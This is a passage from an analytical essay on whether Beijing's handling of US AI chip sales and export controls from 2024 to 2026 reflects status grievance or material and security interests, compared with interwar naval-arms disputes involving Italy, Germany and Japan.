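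Geneva also allows a comparison of Chinese and English statements. If a government complains mainly to please its own citizens, its statements in Chinese should be angrier than those it writes for foreigners. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that a foreign ministry department first posted its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) used "restrictions and suppression" for English readers, which is close to the Chinese term, *dǎyā*. PBS's milder "restrictions and pressure" came from a translator. This is some evidence that the complaint was not made only for the home audience. Both versions were public, though, so neither is evidence of what officials said in private.

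### Companies want chips more than officials do

By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200. The Standard reported that none had received any of the chips, although shortages were forcing Chinese AI services to ration access. Officials in Beijing were still wary of depending on American chips, and had discouraged purchases of the weaker H20 a year earlier.

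Beijing held back Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, so the companies' orders are a poor guide to how much China would privately give up for them. The orders are good evidence of an economic loss to the companies, but the officials' caution suggests that a security interest outweighed that loss, at least for this chip.

Company founders can be more candid than ministers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave an interview to a Chinese technology publication in July 2024, before most foreigners had heard of him. He said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He was speaking in Chinese to a specialist audience and had no negotiation to influence, so his statement is fairly strong evidence that the ban caused a material loss.

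In the same interview, Liang said that China could not remain a follower in AI forever. He cared about China's rank, but he blamed its position on a Chinese habit of imitation, not on American disrespect. The remark is therefore not evidence of a status grievance against the chip controls, though someone coding the interview might mark it as such. Liang was also speaking for DeepSeek, so nothing he said shows what Beijing would accept.

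### Ranking private sources

The sources below run from most to least reliable as evidence of a government's motive.

| Source | Why it is useful | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret instructions to negotiators | A government that misleads its own delegates damages its own bargaining | Early instructions may not include the final position | Tokyo's cable of 28 November 1921 |
| Internal memoranda and minutes | Officials are writing for colleagues | Each ministry argues for its own interests | None yet public on AI controls |
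| Separate records of one private talk by both sides | Each record is a check on the other | Both speakers were trying to persuade | Kato and Balfour, December 1921 |
| A leak from one side | It may reveal a request that nobody made in public | The person leaking chooses what to reveal | The 2025 report on memory chips |
| A government's published summary of a private meeting | It shows which subjects the government wanted known | It is really a public statement | Geneva, May 2024 |
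| Company orders and executives' remarks | They are good evidence of material loss | Companies don't speak for the state | H200 orders; Liang's interview |

Almost everything known about China's private position on AI controls belongs in the bottom three rows. A typical example is the "serious concern" that China's top trade official expressed to his American counterparts on 30 July 2026. CNA's *China expresses 'serious concern' over latest US trade restrictions* (2026) attributed the account to Chinese state media, so the only known record of the private conversation is one Beijing chose to publish.

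Even the best sources can mislead. If Yardley had read Tokyo's cable of 19 November and nothing later, he would have thought 10:7 was Japan's lowest offer, which stopped being true within nine days. Delegates also bargain with their own capitals. When Kato praised the limits on fortifications, he was partly defending a deal he had negotiated himself.

Mentioning status can weaken a government's position even in private. A negotiator who asks to be treated as an equal admits that he isn't one, and a government values recognition less if it had to ask for it. Officials may leave status out of their instructions for the same reason, or because everyone in the ministry already knows how the minister feels.

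Silence about status is much weaker evidence than a complaint about it. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials with a real status grievance mention it in secret instructions 40 per cent of the time, and officials without one do so 5 per cent of the time. A mention would then be eight times as likely if the grievance were real. Silence would be about two-thirds as likely (60 per cent against 95), which should only slightly reduce an analyst's confidence that the grievance is real. Reports that Chinese officials asked for memory chips, and did not ask for respect, are good evidence that they wanted the chips but poor evidence that respect did not matter to them.

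## Watching what states do after concessions and insults

Officials who leave status out of their instructions may still act on it. So it also helps to watch what a government does when its access to chips changes, or when somebody insults or honours it in public. Turning down chips or banning an export costs money, which makes these actions harder to fake than speeches.

The informative episodes are those in which a state gains chips but loses respect, or the reverse. If Washington tightens a control and insults China in the same week, every explanation predicts an angry response. Arden and Belmar, the two invented allies that gave status weights of 1 and 7, can illustrate the informative episodes. Suppose that each values an easing at 4 and a tightening at −4, and that a public insult lowers its rank by one step while an honour raises it by one.

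| Episode | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Eased, with an insult | 4 − 1 = +3, accepts | 4 − 7 = −3, refuses |
| Eased, no insult | +4, accepts | +4, accepts |
| Tightened, no honour | −4, resists | −4, resists |
| Tightened, with an honour | −4 + 1 = −3, resists | −4 + 7 = +3, tolerates it |

The two states react differently only to the mixed episodes. An analyst still needs the plain episodes, because they show how a government behaves over chips when nobody has insulted or honoured it. China's recent history has a possible example for each row.

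| Episode | American measure | Treatment of China | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eased, with an insult | July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | A cabinet member calls the chip America's fourth best and talks of addiction | Discouraged companies from buying it |
| Eased, no comparable insult | December 2025: H200 sales allowed | No similar remark stands out | Let in almost none for about eight months, then a few |
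| Tightened, no comparable honour | Late 2024: wider chip controls | No ceremony like the one in Shenzhen | Banned exports of three minerals to the United States |
| Tightened, with honours | November 2026: rule on remote access | A very warm summit | Threatened countermeasures, then kept the minerals ban on hold |

China acted like Belmar when it turned down chips that came with an insult and when it held back after a painful restriction that came with a friendly summit. But the H200 row fits neither Belmar nor Arden, because both would have accepted an easing that came without an insult. Beijing must have had some other reason to keep the H200 out, and that reason may also explain its response to the H20.

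### The H20 and the word "addicted"

The US government lifted its ban on H20 sales to China on 14 July 2025. The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips. Quartz quotes him as saying Washington wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and software they build on. *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" the same day.

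"Addicted" was a particularly bad choice of word. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* pointed out that the word recalls the Opium Wars, when Britain forced the drug on China and took Hong Kong.

In August the Financial Times reported that some of China's senior leaders had found the remarks "insulting" and that policymakers then looked for ways to restrict purchases (summarized in Mint's *China acts to curb Nvidia chip sales*). About a week after the interview, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the H20, citing security. The state planning commission asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

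This looks like good evidence of a status grievance, but it is weaker once the events are in order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chinese regulators steer AI companies away from the H20 |
| May 2025 | An American congressman proposes tracking functions in exported chips |
| 14 July 2025 | Washington lifts its ban on H20 sales |
| 15 July | Lutnick and Sacks give their interviews |
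| About 22 July | The internet regulator tells companies to stop new orders |
| 31 July | The regulator summons Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" |
| August | Washington issues the first H20 licences; the Financial Times reports the insult |
| September 2025 | The regulator stops orders for a different Nvidia chip |

Regulators were already discouraging purchases ten months before Lutnick spoke. *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) described such guidance when the H20 was still the most powerful chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. The insult cannot have started that policy, though it could have led regulators to make it stricter.

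The timing in July does not settle the question either. Lutnick's interview came one day after the easing, so the notice came about a week after both the insult and the easing. Beijing had no legal H20 sales to discourage between April and July. Once sales could resume, any government that wanted companies to buy Chinese chips had to act quickly, whether or not anyone had insulted it.

### Who the sources were

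The Financial Times relied on three unnamed people. It attributed the claim about the insult to two people with knowledge of "the latest regulatory decision-making", according to ARPU, a newsletter that quotes the original article. These two may have known exactly what the regulators decided but heard only second-hand how senior leaders felt. The third person, whom the paper described as close to the policymakers, said that Lutnick's speech gave the regulators "one more reason" to push companies towards Chinese chips, which implies that the regulators already had others.

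Many news sites repeated the story, but Mint, Engadget and Tom's Hardware all summarised the same report, so their three articles count as one piece of evidence.

Bloomberg's account is the best independent check. Its article of 12 August, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), drew on more than half a dozen people familiar with Beijing's discussions and gave two reasons for the guidance. Officials feared that somebody could track the chips or switch them off remotely, and they wanted Chinese companies to move to domestic suppliers. The article did not mention an insult. Bloomberg's sources may not have known about the insult or wanted to discuss it, but if it had been the main reason, one of them would probably have mentioned it.

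The Financial Times' sources may also have had a motive for stressing the insult. A Chinese official might rather talk about a rude American than about a policy that protected Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, but hurt Alibaba. People who wanted to sell more chips to China could have hoped the story would keep Lutnick quiet. There is no sign that anyone invented the story, and the remark was offensive enough that it very likely angered some leaders.

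### An insult that was also information

Suppose the residents' committee agrees to open the gate for the delivery driver every morning, and the chairman announces that the driver will soon be unable to manage without it. If the driver then parks elsewhere, it may be because he is offended. It may also be because he has realised that the committee plans to make him depend on the gate and then raise the price.

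Lutnick's remark concerned both status and material interests. "Fourth best" was mostly about rank, but the talk of addiction revealed a plan to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. He added that the United States wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build so that China would keep buying. Leaders with no interest in rank would also have had good reason to be alarmed, so an insult that expresses only contempt is a much better test of status grievance.

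Alibaba, ByteDance and others had been telling regulators that their AI work would suffer without Nvidia's chips, according to Mint. The cabinet member's boast about addiction may also have made that argument harder to win. This is the process Ward described, in which a foreign slight helps hardliners defeat moderates, except that here the hardliners could also point to a real danger.

Regulators would probably have discouraged H20 purchases even without Lutnick's insulting remark, but it likely made them act sooner or more firmly. If Washington had retracted the remark but kept the same terms, and orders had then recovered, that would have shown that the insult mattered a good deal.

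### The H200 without the insult

Lutnick was more careful the next time. In November 2025 he said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" about the H200 and would decide himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). When Trump allowed the sales in December, no American official seems to have mocked the chip or its buyers as Lutnick had, though this comparison needs to be checked against interviews from that month.

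The H200 was a much better offer than the H20, with about six times the performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Even so, very few had reached China by 14 July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

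Most of the delay was on the Chinese side. China's planning commission had to approve each purchase, and for months it approved almost none. Meanwhile, Kessler was pressing his staff to process applications faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In the summer Beijing finally let some chips in. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Together with Alibaba, they had obtained approval in January to buy more than 400,000, so the two deliveries came to about 5 per cent of the total. (The article gives 2.5 per cent, which seems to count only one of them.)

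Beijing directed companies to keep most of the remaining chips in Hong Kong, which did not have enough data centre capacity to run them. Nvidia had a reported stock of about 500,000 H200s built mainly for Chinese customers, and running them all would take roughly 625 megawatts. Hong Kong's data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts and already serve other customers. Permission to install chips there was therefore close to a refusal.

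Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that by November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had recorded $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed chips from the same family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

Beijing was stricter about the H200, which came without an insult, than about the H20. Its guidance on the H20 fell short of a ban and was toughest on government and security-related uses, while every H200 purchase needed approval. If anger at Lutnick had been the main reason to refuse chips, we would expect Beijing to have been more lenient about the H200.

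In January 2026, Kessler defended H200 sales on the grounds that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lutnick had the same aim, but Kessler put it politely, and Beijing still limited the chips. So the aim of keeping Chinese developers on American technology probably bothered Beijing more than the tone.

Someone who thinks status mattered has two good replies. Anger from July may have lasted into December, since nobody had taken the remark back. The terms of the H200 sale could also have been offensive in themselves. Washington took a 25 per cent cut, sent each chip through the United States for inspection, and tied China's volume to half of American sales. Wolf's idea of role status fits these terms well, because a country that buys on them is plainly the junior party.

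Neither reply easily explains why Beijing admitted some chips. The terms had not become more respectful by August 2026, but China lacked enough domestic chips to train new models, and the amounts it let in seem to have followed that shortage.

### Backdoors or Huawei?

The security concern about the H20 was plausible. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator, in summoning Nvidia on 31 July, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) traced the concern to a bill that Congressman Bill Foster had proposed in May. Bloomberg reported that Trump officials were also looking into location tracking as a way to catch smugglers. Nvidia told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that its chips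 had no backdoors, but a Chinese official could believe Nvidia and still worry about what American law might later require.

If backdoors had been Beijing's main concern, it should have been most careful in sensitive places, as it was. It should also have feared the H200 more than the H20, because each H200 passes through American territory for testing, where somebody could tamper with it. Yet Beijing eventually allowed thousands of H200s into mainland data centres. Fear of backdoors may explain why it kept Nvidia chips out of government offices, but not why it limited ByteDance to 10,000 of them.

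The summons may also have been a bargaining move. Chen (2025) noted in *For Nvidia* that it came only days after American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Stockholm. Beijing gained something to trade away, or at least showed that it did not regard the H20 as a favour. Lutnick had claimed the chips were part of a deal for Chinese minerals, but Beijing publicly indicated that they were not part of any bilateral deal.

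Support for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers explains more of the details. In the notices, Beijing asked companies why they bought the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. A government concerned only with insults or backdoors would have had little reason to ask this. Beijing had also told domestic data centres to buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese manufacturers. Shares in Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose by their daily limit of 20 per cent on news of the guidance. Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research institute, thought Beijing was creating a captive market just large enough to absorb Huawei's output, while still letting companies buy H20s for the rest of their needs.

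Heim was describing the H20 in August 2025, but his idea predicts what happened to the H200 a year later. If Beijing wants to sell everything Huawei makes, it should keep foreign chips out while Huawei can meet demand and let some in when it can't. A leaked transcript from May 2026, which DeepSeek has not confirmed is genuine, suggests that Huawei was falling far short of demand. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that he asked for 200,000 Huawei chips and received 16,000. DeepSeek had also reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips, so Beijing had a reason to admit Nvidia chips for training in particular.

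Beijing followed the same pattern with other Nvidia chips, and the ceremony of a state visit made it no more willing to buy than politeness had. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* relayed a report that China added the RTX 5090D V2 to a customs blacklist in May 2026, during Trump's state visit, while Nvidia's chief executive was in the country with him.

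Protecting Huawei serves both economic and security interests, which are harder to tell apart. Alibaba and ByteDance lost computing power while Huawei gained customers, so the net effect on China's economy may well have been negative in the short term. Beijing could be accepting that loss to gain independence, or expecting Huawei's future profits to make up for it.

### Two answers to tighter chip controls

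China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 to retaliate against the Biden administration's widening chip controls. The three minerals are used in chips, satellites and military equipment. China produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

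The ban alone is weak evidence of China's motive. Arden and Belmar would both resist tighter controls that came without an honour, and China had lost chips as well as rank. China's choice of target suggests that it wanted to hurt American industry and gain leverage. That fits a material interest, but a humiliated government might also choose a target that would do damage.

Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026. Washington released its rule on remote access eleven days before that date, so Beijing could have retaliated by doing nothing and letting the ban return.

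The rule was harsh enough to justify a response. Its limit on the computing power a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ByteDance's single delivery of 10,000 H200s was about 13 times that limit.

Two days after the rule appeared, Trump landed in Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific economies. Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they hugged briefly while a band played both national anthems. At their talks on 19 November, Trump called Xi a friend and said the two countries would never have a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge. Their conversation ran into an unplanned lunch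 and kept Vladimir Putin waiting.

On 24 November China's commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. A week earlier it had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, and Washington had since put the rule into force. Beijing tolerated the tightening, at least for the moment, as Belmar would have done.

### Was it the warm welcome?

Most of the honours in Shenzhen went to Trump. Xi, as host, gave him a welcome that no other foreign leader had received. If Beijing's grievance is that America does not treat China as an equal, honouring an American president does not address it. China did receive some recognition, because Trump came, praised Xi and spoke of the two of them as jointly in charge. Xi was also partly returning a gesture, since Trump had met him at the airport in Washington in September.

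The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the talks, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted. A government quick to take offence could have treated that timing as a humiliation in front of its guests. Beijing's mild response suggests either that the honours outweighed the bad timing or that neither mattered much.

The truce is a simpler explanation. It gave China lower tariffs in return for minerals. The tariff relief and China's pause on new rare-earth controls were due to end on 10 January, and the extended suspension of the minerals ban would end at about the same time. The earlier suspension had lasted a year, but Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) gave the new one as two months, from 28 November to 27 January. A friendly summit might explain why Beijing held back, but not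 why it did so for only two months. A government that wanted to keep both the truce alive and its threat credible would have reason to choose a short extension.

Beijing also had time to wait. The US government was taking comments on the rule until 19 January, according to National Law Review, and data centres had 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. The new suspension ends between those dates. Beijing could see whether Washington softened the rule and still decide before most existing rentals had to stop.

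Trump himself gave Beijing another reason for restraint. "Trump is Xi's best option," Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. She thought Chinese officials blamed the latest controls on divisions within his administration, and so had a reason to preserve their relationship with him. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected a more hostile Congress in January. If Beijing saw Trump as protection against something worse, it would treat him warmly and avoid embarrassing him, whatever it felt about its status.

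Both governments' descriptions of the rule give this view some support. The US announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), pointed out that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is an odd thing for the Commerce Department to stress about its own rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, a Chinese academic blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". This explanation avoided blaming Trump, but it may not have been accurate, because Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* reports that he had approved action against suspected chip smuggling at least three times in 2026.

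Beijing gained another reason to be hopeful after the summit. On 23 November Trump helped restore Jensen Huang, an outspoken opponent of strict chip controls, as head of Nvidia. The ministry announced its extension within hours. Beijing may have planned the extension long before, but having a powerful ally back in Washington would have made waiting more attractive.

The difference between Beijing's responses in December 2024 and November 2026 is poor evidence that honours softened the later one. In 2024 there was no truce to protect, and President Biden had only weeks left in office, so China had little to gain from his goodwill. By 2026 these and most other conditions had changed. The warm summit and the restraint may also have had a common cause, since two governments that want to avoid a trade war will be friendly in public and postpone their threats.

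Lutnick's case offers an unusual way to separate insults from interests, because he talked of addiction in 2025 but spent much of 2026 resisting tougher action on chips, warning Trump that it could start a trade war. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reported that his department had not added a company to its main export blacklist since October 2025. Beijing should want him gone if it cares most about respect, but should see him as one of its more useful contacts in Washington if it cares most about chips. A record of how Chinese officials treated him in private would be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than another speech about hegemony.

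### Retaliation between summits

On 5 August 2026, Beijing retaliated against the United States despite the truce and in the middle of a run of friendly meetings. It tightened export controls on drones and their main components, began a national-security review of imported printers and copiers, and placed six American entities on a list for countermeasures. It also stopped American certification agencies from carrying out some factory inspections for Chinese agencies. These measures were a response to restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

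Trump had made a state visit to Beijing less than three months earlier, and Xi was due in Washington the following month. If ceremony made Beijing tolerant, this should have been a quiet period. Beijing had also listed ten American entities in June, only weeks after the state visit.

But Beijing chose its targets carefully. The commerce ministry called its response "overall restrained" and said it wanted to preserve stable trade relations. Beijing targeted drones and printers, which were not central to the truce, and kept the minerals ban, which was, on hold. Some of the measures also resembled the American ones they answered. Beijing restricted American inspectors after the American regulator had restricted Chinese testing laboratories.

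Beijing seems to have been willing to retaliate during 2026 as long as it did not break the truce. Bringing back the minerals ban would have broken it, so the extension in November does not show that Beijing had forgiven the rule on remote access, since Beijing could still retaliate in a smaller way.

The next deadline may be a better test than the last one. Suppose the truce lapses on 10 January 2027 while Trump and Xi remain on friendly terms. If Beijing then lets the minerals ban return on 27 January, the truce probably explains its earlier restraint. If Beijing extends the suspension again without getting tariff relief in return, the personal relationship or Trump's usefulness must have mattered more than the truce. Telling respect apart from usefulness would still require a case in which an American leader honoured China but had nothing to offer it.

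### China's own limits on exporting AI

Beijing often says that Washington abuses export controls and stretches the idea of national security. If it objected to such controls on principle, it would not write its own, but on 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they planned to ban or restrict. Twenty-three of them concern AI, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

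The draft would ban exports of the core technology in large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training) or certain world-leading capabilities. The draft named no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The commerce ministry's stated reasons included national security, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

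A month later the same ministry condemned the American rule on remote access. It evidently accepts that a state may withhold AI technology for security reasons, so its complaint must be about how Washington withholds it, or simply about its own country being the target.

Chinese officials could defend both the draft and their objection to the American rule. The draft sorts technologies, and nothing in the report suggests that it sorts countries into tiers. The American rule singles out companies from China and a group of other states under arms embargoes. It also covers data centres in countries such as Malaysia, which the foreign ministry specifically objected to. A government that objected to discrimination or interference abroad, but not to export controls as such, could consistently write this draft and oppose the rule. So could a government that only wanted to keep its own advantages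 and remove America's, so the draft is weak evidence for any of the three motives.

Limits on exporting the largest Chinese models would reduce Alibaba's and Moonshot's foreign business, just as the limits on the H200 reduced the computing power available to Alibaba and ByteDance. In both cases Beijing seemed ready to let its companies lose money to gain control over a technology it considers important, which looks more like a security interest than an economic one.

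Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw the draft as a response to Western countries' demands for control over key technologies. Tom's Hardware noticed something similar in the H200 approvals, where Beijing's case-by-case reviews, quantity caps and rules on location closely resembled Washington's. Matching another state's controls can serve pride as well as security, because a state that can refuse to sell or buy advanced technology no longer looks like a supplicant. But if Beijing had been copying Washington mainly to display its equality, it would have wanted an audience. Regulators instead sent their guidance on Nvidia chips in private notices, which the public learned about from leaks.

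## Offers of equal status without material gain

Any of several motives could explain why Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20. An equal-status offer avoids this problem because it changes only a state's rank. If a government refuses a burdensome limit, then accepts the same limit once the other side adds recognition, the recognition made the difference. In principle this is the clearest test of a status grievance, but governments have rarely made such an offer without offering something else as well.

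Suppose a residents' committee asks a delivery driver to keep his van out of the yard before nine. He refuses because he would lose two deliveries every morning. The committee then offers to add his name to the plaque of founding households if he agrees. Being on the plaque would bring him no money and no extra access. If he now says yes, the honour was worth at least two deliveries a morning to him.

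### Conditions for a valid test

The plaque reveals his motive only if the offer meets four conditions:

- It has to be credible. A chairman can't offer a place on the plaque if the other households will unscrew it next week. Among states, every government whose recognition matters has to join in, and the recipient has to expect them to keep their word.
- It has to be public, because rank consists of what others believe. Publicity has a drawback, though, since a leader may accept a public honour only to win votes at home.
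- It has to be materially empty, now and later. If the founding households also decide next year's gate hours, the driver may want his name on the plaque for the sake of his deliveries.
- The recipient has to accept a limit that costs something, and has to be free to refuse it. A driver whose van has broken down gives up nothing by promising to keep it out of the yard.

How much a state would lose by accepting a limit also matters. Suppose Arden and Belmar, the invented allies with status weights of 1 and 7, are each offered one step up in rank in return for accepting the limit.

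| Yearly cost of the limit | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 1 = +1, accepts | 0 + 7 = +7, accepts |
| 4 | −4 + 1 = −3, refuses | −4 + 7 = +3, accepts |
| 10 | −10 + 1 = −9, refuses | −10 + 7 = −3, refuses |

Only a limit that imposes a loss of between 1 and 7 distinguishes the two. Real negotiators don't know these weights, so they might have to propose limits of several sizes. Even then, a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance.

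Four older disputes over arms and rank come fairly close to the test.

| State | Recognition on offer | What the other powers wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1922–31 | Parity with France in battleships and aircraft carriers, but not in smaller ships | Limits on both fleets | Italy accepted the limits with parity and rejected those without it |
| Germany, 1932–33 | Equality of rights in principle | A return to the disarmament conference | Germany returned, then left under a new government |
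| Japan, 1934–36 | A statement of equal sovereign rights | Agreed building programmes at existing levels | Japan refused and left the treaty system |
| Russia, 1997–98 | A council with NATO and membership of the G8 | Tolerance of NATO's enlargement | Russia tolerated it, then suspended the council's work in 1999 |

### Italy and the unused battleships

In 1922 the Washington Treaty gave Italy and France the same limits, 175,000 tons of capital ships and 60,000 tons of aircraft carriers each. If Italy had wanted parity for military reasons, we might expect it to have built the ships.

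The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Italy the same battleship and aircraft carrier tonnage as France, but Italy mostly didn't build up to it. By the end of 1928 Italy had only four battleships left, about 90,000 tons in all. The treaty allowed it to start replacements from 1927, but it laid down no new battleship until October 1934, nearly two years after France did. It never completed an aircraft carrier. Italy did keep up with France in heavy cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and by the mid-1930s each navy had seven. By 1940 Italy also had more submarines than France.

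At a conference in London in 1930, Italy demanded parity in cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Its foreign minister, Dino Grandi, said that Italy would accept any total, however low, provided no other continental European power had more. France refused, arguing that it had an Atlantic coast and a larger empire to defend, and neither country accepted limits on its smaller ships.

Both the unused tonnage and Grandi's indifference to the total suggest that Italy cared more about parity with France than about the ships. But parity also had military value. France had to divide its navy between two seas, so equal fleets would have given Italy an advantage in the Mediterranean. A low common total would have weakened France while depriving Italy of little, since Italy was poorer and would have struggled to win a building race. Mussolini also had a domestic reason to claim parity, since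 he had promised Italians a great power and the claim cost much less than a fleet.

The next year's negotiations are more revealing. In March 1931 Italy provisionally accepted a British plan that fixed both countries' naval construction until 1936. The plan left France somewhat ahead but specified no ratio between their fleets. It collapsed within weeks in a dispute over how many replacement ships France could start. Italy had evidently been willing to own fewer ships than France for several years, as long as its lower rank was not written into a treaty. This is fairly good evidence that the written rank mattered. It can't show whether Mussolini minded the inferiority itself or only Italians reading about it. If he minded only the second, leaving out the ratio was just a face-saving concession.

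### Germany's equality in principle

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks and military aircraft. Germany walked out of the Geneva disarmament conference in July 1932 and said it would stay away until the other powers recognised its equality. On 11 December the United States, Britain, France and Italy granted Germany equal status in armaments, as Weimarer Republik's *December 1932* records. They left it to the conference to decide what this would mean in practice.

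The chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher, announced Germany's return the following month. According to the Manawatu Standard's *SECURITY FOR ALL* (1933), he insisted that Germany would never sign anything that gave victors and vanquished different rights.

On the status reading, Germany came back to the disarmament conference for a promise that included no soldiers or tanks, and Schleicher's complaint was about being ranked among the defeated. But the promise of equality would soon have to be put into practice, and that would raise Germany's relative strength whether the others disarmed towards its level or it armed towards theirs. The foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, had indicated that Germany would leave again if it disliked the practical arrangements. In November 1932, while still defence minister, Schleicher had approved a plan to expand the army beyond the treaty limit, so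 a declaration that made the limit look out of date was militarily useful to him.

He also needed a success abroad because he governed without a majority in parliament. Even so, he resigned on 28 January 1933, the day after announcing the return to Geneva, and Adolf Hitler became chancellor two days later.

On 14 October 1933 the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, presented a revised plan that would make Germany wait about four years for the weapons other countries had. Germany left the conference the same day and announced that it would also leave the League of Nations. The waiting period treated Germany as a suspect, and Hitler protested against the discrimination. But a government determined to rearm had a strong reason to leave a conference that might restrain it, even if the conference recognized Germany as an equal.

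Germany's return in 1933 is poor evidence of a status grievance because it committed the country only to attending meetings. A different government made the decision to leave, so the departure is not good evidence against a grievance either. Historians would have much better evidence if Schleicher had stayed in office and signed a binding limit on his army in exchange for equality.

### Japan's "shadow without substance"

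Japan accepted a naval ratio of 10:10:6 with the United States and Britain in 1922, after winning limits on American bases in the Pacific. In October 1934 its delegates came to London to propose replacing the ratio with a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three navies. Both the British and the Americans found this unacceptable, according to *NAVAL CONVERSATIONS*, a press report of 7 November.

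Britain then tried something close to an equal-status offer. According to a U.S. State Department document, Simon told the American delegate, Norman Davis, on 6 November that he meant to ask the Japanese whether they would accept a new treaty. Its preamble would acknowledge "the inherent equality of sovereign rights", while its terms would set maximum building programmes "at the existing levels". Japan would have gained formal equality but almost no additional ships. The British thought of it as a "face-saving formula".

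The Japanese ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told Simon that Japan would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance", and asked again for a common upper limit. But according to State Department records, he was confident that Japan would never build up to such a limit. He said it would make "a tremendous difference in Japan" if the others agreed to the principle of parity.

The first remark points towards security and the other two towards status or domestic politics. If Matsudaira was right that Japan would not build the ships, the fleets would have stayed about as unequal under his plan as under Simon's. But the treaty would have publicly listed smaller programmes for Japan under Simon's plan, and the same number for everyone under Matsudaira's. Simon's plan would also have bound Japan to its smaller fleet, while Matsudaira was offering only a prediction.

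An offer that combined a common upper limit in the public treaty with a separate, binding promise to build less would have shown whether Japan cared about rank or wanted more ships, since it should have appealed only to a government that cared about rank. Matsudaira doubted that Tokyo could accept programmes fixed by contract, which suggests that Tokyo wanted to keep its freedom to build. He had not said whether Japan might declare its programme without a contract.

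Parity would also have helped Japan greatly in war. By the square law, an American fleet that lost 30 per cent of its strength crossing the Pacific would have had only about half the fighting power of a Japanese fleet of equal initial strength. A common limit would have restrained the United States more than Japan, because American shipyards could build much faster. In March 1934 Congress had authorised the navy to build up to its treaty strength.

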